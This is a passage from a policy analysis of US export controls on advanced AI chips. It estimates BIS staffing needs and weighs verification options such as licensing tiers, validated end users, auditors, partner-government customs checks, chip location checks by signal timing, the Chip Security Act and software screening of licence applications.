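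British inspectors carried out 383 compliance checks in 2025, up from 270 the year before. They found 24 percent of companies non-compliant at a first check and 18 percent at a routine one. Because the inspectors chose priority sites, these rates don't describe all exporters. The failures ranged from missing paperwork to shipments to countries the licence didn't cover. When inspectors returned to companies that had failed, only 8 percent were still non-compliant. Visits probably help honest companies follow the rules, but they would do less against smugglers who use replicas to deceive inspectors.

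Officials also need to know who is using a licence. Britain has struggled to compile figures on actual use and is now adding a condition that exporters enter their licence reference on customs declarations, as the UK government's *NTE 2026/13* (2026) explains. BIS should require something similar from the start if it exempts small orders.

The use of open licences may be growing. According to the UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026), companies made 523 registrations in the first quarter of 2026, before the new licence, compared with a quarterly average of 362 since 2008, and the government issued 16 percent fewer individual licences than average. One quarter of data can't show that the rise in registrations caused the fall in individual licences. The government expanded its open licences again in October, according to its *Notices to exporters*.

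#### Singapore on two lists

Britain added Singapore to a list of trusted destinations five months before the United States named it as a diversion risk. Both decisions may be reasonable, because Britain was considering a wide range of dual-use goods and excluded certain items for Singapore, while the United States was considering advanced chips. Singapore belongs to none of the four main international export-control groups, so a scheme based on membership would have kept it off Britain's list.

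Britain chose the new destinations by reviewing its past decisions and finding that officials had consistently approved exports there. BIS could do this cheaply, since it already has the records. But an approval shows only what officials believed when they read the application, so for chips BIS would also need to use later checks on whether the goods stayed where they were supposed to.

The European Union is more cautious. Its general authorisation for low-risk destinations covers nine countries, including Britain, Japan and the United States, but none of Britain's additions. In September 2026, the EU added some advanced computing chips to its control list, according to *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The general authorisation could spare exporters many individual applications for those chips, unless the EU excludes the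 chips from it. The European Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* is part of an evaluation of the whole regulation. That evaluation would be a good opportunity to measure how much staff time general authorisations save.

### Proposals and their critics

Some American proposals would simplify the controls by judging companies rather than countries. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, favour a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers, with exemptions for companies that have good compliance records. Smugglers would then gain little by switching countries. But BIS would have to assess thousands of companies instead of dozens of countries, and a clean record may only mean that nobody has checked. Super Micro was an established manufacturer when its co-founder allegedly helped to divert servers.

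rebuilding.tech proposes conditional controls, under which buyers in most countries could have chips if they accepted certain security measures. The essay claims that this needs no additional government spending, which seems optimistic. Even if companies pay for the measures, BIS officials have to decide whether a buyer meets the conditions and investigate when something goes wrong.

The Diffusion Rule also made exceptions for transactions that BIS considered low-risk (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework*, 2025), but critics still found it too rigid, including FDD in *Trump Administration Discards Proposed Framework for Preventing Diversion of AI Tech* (2025). FDD also noted that the Trump administration had offered no clear alternative.

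The most serious complaint about crude tiers is that they penalise honest buyers. In the 40-country example, the short list covers 300,000 chips, of which 270,000 go to lawful users. A university in a listed country has to wait for a licence because of smugglers it has no connection to. SIA warned that complicated rules would push such customers towards non-American cloud providers. Its members want to sell more chips, but the concern is reasonable, and BIS would also lose its records of buyers who switch to foreign suppliers.

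Even a more detailed country rating would treat honest and dishonest buyers in the same country alike. Exempting small orders helps a buyer such as a university, but larger honest buyers need some way to earn lighter treatment, such as validated end-user status. Their governments also need to know what would get the country off the list.

### The smallest workable scheme

BIS could combine a short list of countries with a quarterly score, a small-order exemption and random audits. It would keep the existing restrictions on China and other arms-embargoed countries. The Secretary can already extend the list under the power to designate countries, though the exemption would probably require amending the rule. The thresholds below are illustrative, and BIS would have to adjust them after a year's experience.

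The scheme needs three inputs: chip imports by country, measured in computing power; foreign trade records that can reveal mismatches with China; and a log of smuggling cases and end-use checks. Sellers would report every unlicensed order with the buyer's name, ultimate owner and delivery address. BIS would need those reports to add up split orders and to choose audits at random.

The decision rule has three steps:

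1. Every quarter, an analyst scores each country. Two points trigger a full review, which BIS must finish within 90 days.
2. If the review estimates that more than 1,000 H200-equivalents leak each year, BIS requires licences for that country. Buyers that receive no more than 1.6 million TPP a year, counted together with companies under the same owner, are exempt.
3. BIS audits 5 percent of all unlicensed orders, in listed and unlisted countries alike.

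Each listing would expire after two years unless a new review supported it, so BIS would have to look again at a country that had improved. The country's government could also ask for an earlier review if it had new evidence, such as customs records or successful prosecutions.

The rule would still be crude in places, since a large importer could go on the list even if it leaked only a few percent of its chips.

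The 40-country example gives a rough idea of the staff required. It assumes 12 full reviews a year, including two for new smuggling routes. It also allows 20 hours, rather than the average eight, for each of the 250 large applications that remain, because big orders need more time.

| Task | Calculation | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly scores | 40 countries × 4 × 3 hours | 480 |
| Full reviews | 12 × 300 hours | 3,600 |
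| Random audits of documents | 73 × 10 hours | 730 |
| Large applications | 250 × 20 hours | 5,000 |
| Total | | 9,810 |

At 1,500 hours per person, that work would take between six and seven people. A manager, a data specialist and one export control officer abroad, who could make about eight visits for each full review, would bring the team to roughly ten. If large applications took 40 hours instead of 20, BIS would need three or four more people. The estimate excludes reviewers in other departments, criminal investigators and enforcement of the separate control on data centres that serve Chinese companies.

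## Moving the checking to companies, partner governments and devices

Even the ten-person team would have to read every large application itself. BIS could reduce that work by shifting part of the checking to the buyer, the exporter, a foreign customs service or the chip's own electronics. Avellar and Grunewald favour this approach because they doubt that even the $450 million requested for 2027 would fully close the agency's resource gap.

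Whoever does the checking usually gains from a favourable result. A data-centre operator wants more chips, a manufacturer wants the sale, and a government wants the investment. BIS therefore still has to decide what counts as evidence and who may supply it, independently test a sample of that evidence, and punish false reports.

### Validated end users

A data centre that wants to become a validated end user must submit one large file covering its owners, customers, security and plans for complying with US export law, and must accept visits by US officials. Once BIS and the other departments approve the file, the operator's inventory logs and half-yearly reports replace individual licence applications.

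Giving a company validated status can save licensing officers a lot of work. BIS expected roughly 1,000 extra applications a year after it ended that status for three chipmakers in China, or some 330 per company. At eight hours per application, each company's status had been saving about 2,700 hours a year, nearly two officers' work.

A chip factory buys many different machines and parts, however, while a data centre may receive only a few big deliveries. Suppose that BIS spends 600 hours on a data centre's file and 150 hours a year on its reports and a visit, and that a large licence application takes 20 hours. These figures are only assumptions, but they show how the costs fall:

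- First year: (600 + 150) ÷ 20 ≈ 38 applications to break even
- Over three years: (600 + 3 × 150) ÷ (3 × 20) ≈ 18 applications a year to break even

Validating an operator that needs 20 licences a year would take BIS extra time in the first year and save it some by the third. If one licence can cover everything the building needs, validated status saves no time. Validated status also carries a different risk from individual licences, because a mistake in the approval file affects every shipment until somebody notices, rather than just one sale.

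The operator pays for the guards, the security systems and the record-keeping, and BIS pays for the review. But the operator also writes the inventory that its approval depends on. BIS can compare the serial numbers in each report with the sellers' delivery records, but a dishonest operator could copy the delivery list, so officers would still need to choose some serial numbers at random and ask to see those machines at short notice.

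### Outside auditors and cloud companies

BIS could also accredit private auditors, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest, although no such system exists yet. Under their proposal, auditors would confirm that an exporter had identified a customer's owners and directors and resolved any warning signs. BIS officers would then read only the high-risk cases.

Exporters would presumably pay the auditors, so auditors who want repeat business would have a reason to be lenient. BIS could reduce this problem by assigning auditors itself and repeating a small share of their work. An exporter might also fail to report a customer. To catch this, Avellar and Grunewald propose software that compares the audit reports with licences and shipping records and lists any large customer without a report.

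Auditors could do some inspections by video. A data centre employee carries a camera through the building while the auditor chooses which racks to open and asks for unscripted actions, such as holding up a code sent a moment earlier. This avoids travel, but software can now generate convincing live video. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as medium and that of an in-person visit as high.

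Auditors could also help enforce the November 2026 control on data centres that serve Chinese companies, using billing and allocation logs to see which customers had which chips. They would need to check the number of chips allocated at one time, since the rule limits computing power rather than the total work done over a month. The operator pays for the logs and could understate a Chinese customer's share, so an auditor should check that the total hours billed to all customers are consistent with the building's chips and electricity use.

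### The January 2026 rule for chips to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handed exporters much of the checking when it relaxed its policy on Nvidia's H200 and similar chips in January 2026. An exporter gets case-by-case review only if it supplies nine certifications, some of which rest on information from the Chinese buyer. Otherwise, BIS presumes it will refuse the application. The table groups the main conditions, and its last column lists suggested checks, not BIS's actual procedure.

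| What the exporter certifies | Who holds the evidence | How BIS could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's performance is within the limits | An independent US laboratory | Retest a few chips |
| China and Macau receive no more than half as much computing power from this chip as US customers have | The exporter | Compare its sales figures with export filings and US customers' records |
| The sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American users | The exporter and its chip manufacturer | Ask American customers about late deliveries |
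| No military user will receive the chips or use them remotely | The buyer; intelligence agencies | Trace owners and compare intelligence records |
| The buyer screens its cloud customers, and the exporter has listed remote users from China, Russia and six other places | The buyer | Compare the list with usage logs |
| The buyer has described its physical security | The buyer | Visit the site |

The laboratory check is the best protected against cheating. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It chooses its own sample from each batch, and BIS can disqualify it at any time. But its tests confirm only how fast the chip is and can't identify who will use it.

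The testing requirement would also presumably expose foreign-made chips to the 25 percent import tariff, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), and the exporter may pass that cost on to the buyer.

Other conditions require BIS to assess supply across an entire market. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argued that a shortage of memory chips would limit approvals, because exporters must certify that sales to China will not cause a shortage in the United States (Bloomberg Government, *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says*, 2026). To check that certification, an official would have to estimate what Nvidia could have built for American customers with the same memory.

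Customer screening is the condition most relevant to diversion. In February 2026, Nvidia had not agreed to it, according to Reuters reporting cited in BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026). Commerce Secretary Lutnick replied that Nvidia "must live with" the terms.

Exporters can screen customers honestly and still miss a threat. In a January letter, the House Select Committee on China (2026) said that when Nvidia gave technical support to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, DeepSeek was on no US blacklist and nothing in the public record identified it as a military contractor. The committee now considers DeepSeek a security threat, but an exporter that searched every public list at the time would have found no reason to refuse it.

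The rule also requires a buyer that rents out computing power to get permission before giving undisclosed users the weights of models trained on the chips. Copying a weights file can take only minutes and leaves nothing missing from an inventory, so BIS has almost no way to check compliance from outside.

Exporters have a reason to be careful because they can be punished for false certifications. JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* predicted applications from exporters with "the courage and wherewithal" to file them.

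### Licences for nearly 880,000 chips

On 19 November 2026, Representative Brian Mast published normally confidential licensing records. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). That is about 26 percent. BIS granted the approvals between December 2025 and May 2026, so some may predate the January rule.

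The records list approvals that BIS had marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 150,000 for ByteDance and its subsidiary, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. Nvidia reportedly said later that it had stopped shipping H200s to China despite having some licences.

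According to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), 21 applications covered all 879,868 chips, an average of about 42,000 chips each. The number of applications is therefore a very poor measure of what is at stake in them.

Whether the conditions save staff time depends on how thoroughly BIS verifies them. If officers spent ten hours on each certification, the work would be:

- The 21 approved applications: 21 × 9 × 10 = 1,890 hours, or about 1.3 officers for a year
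- The 100 additional applications that BIS expected each year: 100 × 9 × 10 = 9,000 hours, or six officers

Without the certifications, 100 applications at 20 hours each would take 2,000 hours. Exporters collect the facts for officials, but verifying those facts properly could take more than four times as long as an ordinary review. BIS estimated only the exporters' paperwork, at 28.3 additional hours a year for all 100 applications, or about 17 minutes each. That seems low, since reading the conditions alone could take about that long.

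Evidence suggests that officials did not verify enough. BIS approved a Chinese company, New Matrix, to build H200s into servers. When New York Times reporters visited its registered address in Beijing, they found an empty shell of a building with wires hanging from the ceiling (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026, translated into Turkish as *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*). The company was 17 months old and was not listed in the building's directory. The reporters also found an empty office at the address of a second approved company (Tom's Hardware, *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*).

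An empty registered office does not prove diversion, since a company may work elsewhere. But Chinese company records also linked New Matrix's owner to an investment fund that the United States blacklisted in 2024, according to 彭 (2026), in *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」*. Two analysts suspected that New Matrix was a front company, though no government has confirmed this. One visit and one ownership search would have raised questions about the office and the owner before BIS granted the licence.

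A certification can also go out of date. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, and the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Being on the list does not automatically bar a company from receiving chips, but it would be sensible for BIS to check each buyer again just before shipment, particularly when months have passed since the approval.

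### Permits and customs checks in Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysian customs officers can inspect shipments in Port Klang, which BIS cannot do from Washington. In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring permits for the export, transshipment and transit of advanced American AI chips. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance.

The permits mainly record shipments by people who obey the rules, since a smuggler who repacks servers in unmarked boxes will not apply for one. But comparing permits with imports can still help officials expose him. Suppose Malaysia imports 100,000 chips and issues permits for 30,000 to leave. The other 70,000 should still be in the country, so if inspectors count only 60,000 in data centres and warehouses, they have 10,000 left to find.

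Malaysia pays for the permits and customs checks. Its government has a reason to look for smugglers, because it wants to get off the American list, but it also has reasons to keep quiet about those it finds, because it wants data-centre investment and every case it uncovers could be used against it in Washington. BIS could ask for the permit and import records rather than a summary, compare them with the sellers' figures and join Malaysian officers on a random sample of visits. Malaysia's questions to its customs officers in November suggest that nobody had been comparing the records routinely.

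Customs checks would help less in Singapore, because many of the chips sold through companies there never enter the country. The useful evidence is in invoices, bank records and company files, which Singaporean police can demand and BIS cannot.

Singapore pays for investigations such as its 2025 fraud case and has a reputation as a business hub to protect, so it has a reason to act against obvious fraud but perhaps less reason to search for cases nobody has noticed. Each quarter, BIS could send a random sample of Singapore invoices along with the suspicious ones and ask for proof of delivery. An export control officer in the destination country could check a few addresses. The two governments could include this in the arrangements they agreed to work on in November.

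Partner governments' checks also create work for BIS, which has to send the requests, read the replies and protect any intelligence behind them. A partner that gets nothing in return may eventually stop answering.

### How a chip's reply reveals its distance

A trusted "landmark" server at a known location can send an AI chip a random number, and the chip uses its built-in secret key to sign a reply that no other chip could produce. The server measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip takes at least one millisecond for every 100 kilometres of distance:

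Maximum distance = speed in fibre × round-trip time ÷ 2

Timing a chip's reply to a server can confirm that the chip is nearby, but not that it is far away. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be in China or next door on a slow network.

Ordinary networks make this harder. The reply passes through the host computer's software, its network card and the internet, each of which adds an unpredictable delay. The operator of the test has to allow for this or it will reject honest chips. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate how far away a smuggler could hide a chip behind a direct fibre link:

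Hidden distance = speed in fibre × (longest accepted time − fastest honest time) ÷ 2

An allowance of 20 milliseconds can hide a distance of 2,000 kilometres, enough to reach from Kuala Lumpur to the Chinese island of Hainan. Rajaraman and colleagues propose putting a 5G radio inside the chip's package so that the reply bypasses the host computer. In their simulations, this cut the variation to 2.6 milliseconds and exposed every attempt to relay signals from 300 kilometres away. They have not built the system, which would need new hardware and a private 5G station at every site.

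False alarms could also overwhelm a small agency. If a test wrongly rejects one honest reply in 1,000, daily checks on 100,000 chips would produce 100 false alarms a day, or 36,500 a year. That is more than the licence applications BIS processed in 2025. Rajaraman and colleagues would flag a chip only if it failed at least nine of its last 1,000 checks. A chip that failed every daily check would be flagged after nine days, while an honest chip would reach nine failures in about one in a million such 1,000-check periods. That estimate assumes failures are independent, so a network fault affecting a whole data centre could still flag thousands of honest chips.

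#### What the signals miss, and what they cost

The method works only when the chip is running and connected, so it cannot track a server through a port or find one in a warehouse. BIS would need to set a deadline for chips to connect after delivery and have a way to investigate those that stop connecting. Otherwise, a smuggler could avoid detection by keeping them offline. Hackers can also compromise a landmark server. Like a physical visit, the method cannot show who is renting the chip.

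Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. At about $648,000 per overseas officer, the servers would cost as much each year as four to 19 officers. Chip manufacturers would probably pay this annual cost. Engineers have tested a basic version on Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly starting with its newer Blackwell chips.

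Rajaraman and colleagues note that Nvidia's existing fleet-management service is voluntary and runs on software that data-centre operators can disable. A mandatory system would be harder to avoid, but a manufacturer that ran it would be checking its own customers and might be slow to report a large one. BIS should therefore receive the raw timings, run a few landmark servers of its own and send officers to inspect a random sample of chips, including some that passed.

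### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make such checks compulsory. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The approved version would give the Secretary of Commerce up to one year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported advanced chips, according to the text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026).

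Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) explains that facility inspections or company attestations could satisfy the bill in place of a timing signal. The choice matters a great deal for BIS's workload, because signals would give it data to analyse and alarms to follow up, inspections would need people, and attestations would add documents to verify. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the bill calls the inspections "periodic", which would allow a schedule that smugglers could predict.

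SIA called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately the company could meet them. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. A prototype exists and a product is in development, so it is hard to argue that the requirements are infeasible, but neither shows how well the method would resist a determined smuggler.

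Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding several chip bills to the annual defence bill. The negotiated defence bill released on 8 December includes the Chip Security Act, according to the Swedish news report *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026). Both chambers still had to vote on it. If the one-year deadline survives and the bill becomes law this month, BIS could have until December 2027 to write the requirement.

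### Screening applications with software and AI

Exporters can already buy software that searches company records for links between a customer and blacklisted parties. Avellar and Grunewald propose a BIS website where exporters would upload contracts, shipping papers and ownership records for a language model to check. BIS has watch lists and plans to fund better analytics, but there are no public results from it using an AI system to sort licence applications.

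The easiest gains would come from comparing records. Software could list buyers whose shipments exceed their licences, or whose serial numbers appear at two addresses. It could also check the reports that exporters must now file on sales to American companies in the five listed countries. These tasks depend more on consistent data than on advanced AI.

Judging whether an applicant is honest is harder, because most applicants are. Suppose 1 percent of BIS's 30,500 applications a year involve planned diversion. A tool catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones:

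- Diverters flagged: 305 × 90% ≈ 275
- Honest applicants flagged: 30,195 × 5% ≈ 1,510
- Diverters missed: about 30

Officers would have about 1,785 applications to examine closely. At eight hours each, this would take between nine and ten officers, while examining all 30,500 as closely would take more than 160. But about 85 percent of the flagged applicants would be honest, so BIS could not refuse a licence just because the software had flagged the application.

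BIS would pay for its own system, and exporters for commercial ones. An exporter that wants a sale may choose the software that raises the fewest objections, and a smuggler can keep rewriting an application until it passes. The company records the software relies on may be incomplete, and the software is hard to train because BIS seldom learns whether an approved buyer later diverted the goods.

To check the system for errors, officers would have to examine some of the applications it had cleared. In the example, a random sample of 300 would have about a 73 percent chance of containing none of the 30 missed diverters. BIS could learn more by adding test applications based on known front companies and counting how many the system clears.
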